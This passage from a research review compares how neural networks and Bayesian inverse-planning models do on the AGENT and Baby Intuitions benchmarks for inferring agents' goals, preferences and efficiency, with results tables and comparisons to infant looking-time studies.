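With recordings, adding the embeddings raised the reward from 14.2 to 23.5. Both versions used the same kind of planner and had access to the ego agent's preferences, so the gain came from the information in the embeddings. The reward was still far below the 42.0 earned by agents that had trained together.

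Most of the benefit seems to come from the character embedding. In a separate test with two ToMCAT agents, the character embedding alone raised the team's reward from 9.4 to 18.9, the mental-state embedding alone to 12.1, and both together to 22.8. The planner also received the last 16 observations, which cover the same recent events as the mental-state embedding. Without those observations, the mental-state embedding helped more than the character embedding (9.5 against 6.2).

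Without recordings, the embeddings gave no advantage, although the network still learned about its teammates during the episode. The average probability it assigned to the teammate's true role rose to as much as 0.89, whereas with recordings it was close to 1 from the start. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the planner could not use uncertain embeddings because it had always received four past episodes in training.

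ToMCAT also averages the past episodes, whereas ToMnet sums them. The average omits the number of episodes, which is what separated the estimates of 0.25 and 0.40 for the random agents. The planner did not need this number in training because every example had exactly four past episodes. But an ego agent that meets a stranger needs to account for how much evidence it has, and Sequeira and colleagues propose training with varying numbers of past episodes, including none. Their "unknown" teammates had the same seven roles as the agents in the training data and were new only in that the ego agent had no recordings of them.

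## Do theory-of-mind networks carry their understanding of goals to new situations?

ToMnet's training and test mazes came from the same generator. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) argue in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that such a test makes it hard to measure how abstract a network's knowledge is. A network that has learned which object an agent wants should still predict the agent's path after that object has moved or a wall has disappeared.

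### Surprise as a test

Psychologists test whether infants can apply their understanding of goals to new situations. In one experiment, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. After the toys swapped places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. Reaching left was the more familiar movement, so the infants seem to have expected the hand to reach for the same toy, not the same place.

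For a network, researchers measure prediction error instead of looking time. The network processes videos of an agent, followed by two possible endings, one in character and one out of character. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the out-of-character ending produces the larger error, so guessing gives 50%. The out-of-character ending usually looks more like the earlier videos, so a network that only extrapolates familiar movements can score well below 50%. The score depends only on which error is larger, so errors of 5 and 6 count the same as errors of 1 and 10.

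### The AGENT benchmark

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, made 8,400 short 3D animations in which a cone, cube or sphere moves past obstacles to reach objects. They fall into four scenarios:

- **Goal preferences.** The agent has chosen one of two objects. It should choose the same one when the objects swap places or the obstacles change.
- **Action efficiency.** The agent has jumped over a wall. It should stop jumping when the wall is gone.
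- **Unobserved constraints.** The agent makes a detour behind a screen. When the screen falls, there should be an obstacle that explains the detour.
- **Cost-reward trade-offs.** The agent crosses a medium obstacle for one object but only an easy obstacle for another. When both objects are present, it should choose the first.

Each scenario has between two and five types of trial, designed to catch simple shortcuts. Training videos show only in-character behaviour.

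Shu and colleagues had 300 people rate how surprising they found a quarter of the test videos. The average rating was higher for the out-of-character video in every pair, and individual raters ordered 91% of pairs correctly.

### A graph network and an inverted planner

ToMnet-G is a version of ToMnet with a graph network as its state encoder:

1. It represents the agent, the objects and the obstacles as nodes. Each node's vector gives the entity's class, colour and bounding box.
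2. After message passing, the network keeps the embedding of the agent's node.
3. It computes a character embedding from the earlier videos, combines it with the embedding of the test scene's starting state, and predicts the agent's whole path.
4. The surprise rating measures how far the actual path is from the predicted one.

The other model, BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge), has physics and planning built in:

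1. It rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator, with blocks for obstacles and spheres for everything else.
2. It proposes values for physical quantities such as friction, for the reward the agent gets from each object, and for the cost of the force needed to move.
3. A planner finds the path with the highest reward minus cost under those values.
4. BIPaCK compares this path with the one the agent took. If the distance between them is D, the likelihood of the proposed values is e^(−0.2D).
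5. It plans a path through the test scene with the values that fit best, weighted by their probability, and uses the expected distance to the actual path as its surprise rating.

A planner normally turns desires into actions. BIPaCK runs it in reverse, searching for desires that would have produced the observed actions. Suppose the planned path is at distance 5 from the real one if the agent likes blue, and at distance 20 if it likes red. The likelihoods are 0.37 and 0.018, so the evidence favours blue by 20 to 1. Raileanu and colleagues' ego agent did something similar, using its own policy instead of a planner. *Dangerous Ground*, a study of infants aged 12 to 15 months, concludes that infants also reason this way, because they inferred how much an agent valued a goal from the danger it accepted to reach it.

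The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ordered correctly. Both received exact object positions from the simulator.

| Training | Model | Preferences | Efficiency | Hidden obstacles | Trade-offs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | ToMnet-G | 84 | 98 | 89 | 89 | 90 |
| All scenarios | BIPaCK | 99 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| Same scenario, tested type left out | ToMnet-G | 75 | 66 | 69 | 48 | 65 |
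| Same scenario, tested type left out | BIPaCK | 98 | 97 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
| Tested scenario left out | ToMnet-G | 71 | 65 | 73 | 75 | 71 |
| Tested scenario left out | BIPaCK | 98 | 95 | 87 | 92 | 94 |

When trained on everything, ToMnet-G has an average accuracy within a point of a single person's, but it does poorly on some preference trials. In two types of preference trial, the object the agent likes less is behind the harder obstacle, and ToMnet-G ordered every pair correctly. In the two types where both objects are equally hard to reach, it scored 57% and 67%. Shu and colleagues explain that it had learned to predict movement away from the harder obstacle, which it can do without knowing what the agent prefers.

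The comparison shows that describing a scene as related objects is not enough for this kind of generalisation. BIPaCK assumes that agents act rationally, but it also has a physics simulator and a rule that goals are always objects, so the rationality assumption may not be what ToMnet-G is missing. The comparison also doesn't measure the graph's contribution, because Shu and colleagues don't report results for ToMnet-G without a graph.

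BIPaCK's main assumption is also the principle the designers used to decide which endings were in character, though the match is incomplete because the videos came from hand-written movement rules in a different physics simulator. Among the efficiency trials, BIPaCK did worst on those where the agent jumped over a low wall. Its estimate of the effort needed to jump was wrong, so it predicted that the agent would walk around the wall.

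### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues' benchmark uses flat shapes in a 10 × 10 grid, seen from above. Eight videos introduce an agent, and a ninth is the test. There are five tasks:

- **Preference.** The two objects swap places, and the agent should go to the same object, not the same location.
- **Multi-agent.** Choosing the other object should be more surprising from the familiar agent than from a newcomer.
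- **Inaccessible goal.** Choosing the other object should be less surprising when walls enclose the favourite.
- **Efficient action.** The agent should take the shortest path around rearranged walls, unless it made pointless detours before.
- **Instrumental action.** The agent should fetch a key only when a green barrier blocks its way to the object.

The 28,000 training episodes cover simpler tasks that a network has to combine in the tests. In one task, the agent chooses between two objects right beside it, and in another it walks to a single distant object. The preference test has two distant objects.

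Gandhi and colleagues based three baselines on ToMnet. The first is feed-forward. It averages embeddings of separate moments, much like Grover and colleagues' encoder, and predicts the agent's next movement. The second is recurrent and reads the moments in order with an LSTM. The third is also recurrent but predicts the next video frame.

Later models took different approaches. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold used a video transformer, which attends across frames. In *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) built IRENE, which combines a graph network with a transformer. In *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) built HBToM, which inverts a planner as BIPaCK does.

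| Test | Feed-forward | Recurrent | Recurrent, video | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Familiar path, now inefficient | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Efficient or inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
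| No barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Barrier not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 52.4 | 97.0 |
| Barrier in the way | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

The feed-forward network scored 26.3% on preference, worse than guessing, because it learned where the agent went instead of which object it went to. The recurrent baselines made little use of the earlier videos and predicted that the agent would move to the nearer object in about 70% of trials. All three were good at finding short paths, but the recurrent ones predicted short paths even for agents that had never taken them.

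### What the graph in IRENE contributes

IRENE uses the benchmark's data files, which list each item's type, position, colour and shape, to build a graph of every frame. The edges stand for spatial relations such as "adjacent" or "to the left of", and each relation has its own weights. After two rounds of message passing, IRENE averages the nodes into one vector per frame. A transformer summarises the frames of each of the eight earlier videos together with the agent's actions, and the average of these summaries describes the agent. A feed-forward network combines this average with the current frame to predict the agent's next position.

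None of the ablations removes the graph. However, Bortoletto and colleagues trained a version with an LSTM in place of the transformer, which is fairly close in design to the recurrent baseline. Both use an LSTM for each video, average the results and predict movement, but the baseline encodes images instead of graphs.

| Test | Images, LSTM | Graph, LSTM | Graph, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.3 | 48.2 | 48.5 |
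| Multi-agent | 48.2 | 49.7 | 79.4 |
| Inaccessible goal | 81.6 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| Efficient or inefficient agent | 56.5 | 52.4 | 85.7 |
| No barrier | 98.8 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| Barrier not in the way | 78.2 | 53.3 | 52.4 |
| Barrier in the way | 56.8 | 83.2 | 83.5 |

(Bortoletto and colleagues give IRENE's multi-agent score as 79.4 in the ablations and 74.9 in the main comparison.)

Replacing images with graphs changed results on the barrier tests and little else. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer changed results on the two tests that depend on which agent the network has been watching. The graph version also received a ready-made list of objects, while the baseline had to find them in the image, so some or all of the difference on the barrier tests may come from that list. The comparison between the LSTM and the transformer has no such confound.

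The graph versions also gained on one barrier test and lost on the other two. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute the lower scores to those two tests being passable with a simple rule, going straight to the object. But a network that understood barriers would pass them too. IRENE's scores look more like those of a network that predicts a trip to the key when there is a barrier, whether or not the barrier is in the way.

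The type of message passing matters too. With a simpler graph layer, IRENE fell to chance on the multi-agent test and to 48.0% when the barrier was in the way. With edges only between neighbouring items, it reached 98.2% on the multi-agent test and 99.7% at telling efficient agents from inefficient ones. But this version scored 31.7% on the familiar path that had become inefficient, which means it usually found the efficient path more surprising. It therefore probably reached 99.7% without understanding what makes an agent efficient. Its multi-agent score is also doubtful, because it was at chance on preference. When a familiar agent and a newcomer both choose the other object, a network can pass just because its predictions are less wrong for newcomers.

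### A Bayesian solution

HBToM starts with two unknowns for each agent, its preferences and its efficiency β. It assumes that the agent picks a goal according to its preferences, leaving out any object it can't reach, and then chooses actions with probability

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is minus the cost of reaching the goal after taking action a in state s. If one move leads to a path of cost 5 and another to a path of cost 7, an agent with β = 1 picks the cheaper one 88% of the time. With β = 0 it picks at random.

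Suppose HBToM starts with a uniform prior over preferences and observes an agent choose blue over red eight times. It then gives blue a (1 + 8)/(2 + 8) = 90% probability of being the next goal. If the agent goes to red, HBToM's estimate of the goal shifts a long way, and it counts the shift as surprise. If walls enclose the blue object, red is the only possible goal, so the estimate does not shift. HBToM also measures surprise by how far its estimate of β moves and by how improbable the observed movements are. Three small classifiers turn these measures into plausibility ratings, which HBToM multiplies together.

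Bortoletto and colleagues decline to compare IRENE with HBToM, objecting to HBToM's strong assumptions and to the fact that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tuned the classifiers on synthetic data resembling the test. The tuning explains little of the gap on preference, because each classifier has just one weight and one constant, far too few to teach a model what preferences are. The assumptions matter more, because HBToM's designers wrote in the rules of the grid, including how keys and locks work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that writing in such rules gets harder as environments become more realistic. The lack of images cannot explain why HBToM beats IRENE, since both receive a symbolic description of the scene.

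### How infants do on the same test

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed videos from the benchmark to 58 infants aged about 11 months. The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in the preference task (p = 0.049) and when an efficient agent took a needless detour (p = 0.008). Both results repeated those of a smaller experiment. Looking times did not differ reliably in the other four tests.

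The infants may have failed some tests because of the videos' design. For example, they had never handled a key like the one on the screen, and in the multi-agent test the newcomer, who appeared only in the expected ending, may have held their attention. Even so, the benchmark does not establish that infants have all the abilities it tests. IRENE's largest gains were on tests where infants showed no reliable effect, and it was at chance on the preference test, where infants did show an effect. The video transformer passed both tests that infants passed, though Hein and Diepold found that it tends to exploit peculiarities of the training data.

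### Would wider training close the gap?

An 11-month-old has watched people act for most of its life, whereas ToMnet-G learned from 1,920 trials. Shu and colleagues accept that training from scratch on AGENT alone will not work. They suggest either building assumptions into the model or training it on a wider range of physical scenes. Gandhi and colleagues also allow models to have other training before their test.

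ToMnet-G's results give this reply some support. When it trained only on the other efficiency trials, it correctly ordered 5% of the pairs in which the out-of-character agent passed through a wall. When it trained on the three other scenarios and no efficiency trials, it ordered 85% of these pairs correctly. Its score on trade-offs rose from 48% to 75% with the same switch to training on other scenarios. The wider training also included more trials, so variety may not be the only cause. ToMnet-G still scored 23 points below BIPaCK overall.

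Training on more tasks does not always help. Bortoletto and colleagues trained IRENE on every combination of the four training tasks, and its preference score never rose above 50%. The video transformer's score of 80.8% suggests that the training episodes contain enough evidence about preferences, so the problem was probably IRENE's network or training method. Leaving out the training task with keys and barriers raised IRENE's average on the three instrumental tests from 71.5% to 80.4%, because IRENE then ignored barriers, which is the right policy in two of them.

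Learned models might also have an advantage outside such tests. Mao and colleagues point out that models of rational action do not properly account for people's limited information, time and mental capacity. Some researchers hope that networks trained directly on human behaviour will learn these limits without anyone specifying them. Neither benchmark can test this, because the agents in both are simple programs.

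HBToM and BIPaCK still appear to have the best published scores on the two benchmarks. Few models have been tested on AGENT, partly because its designers released no model code. Bortoletto and colleagues tried to rebuild the models from the paper but gave up, so ToMnet-G's scores come from only one team.

No scores for large general-purpose models seem to be available on either benchmark. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) comes closest, because its questions about intentions include animations like AGENT's. It found that models that process both images and text were better at judging what someone wants than what someone can see. But answering a question about one scene is a different task from rating one of two endings as more surprising, so these results don't show whether the newer models would fail as the older ones did. The older models were small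 networks that learned about agents only from the simple animations supplied with each benchmark. Anyone who tests a current model will need new scenes, because both benchmarks have been public since 2021 and the model may have been trained on them.
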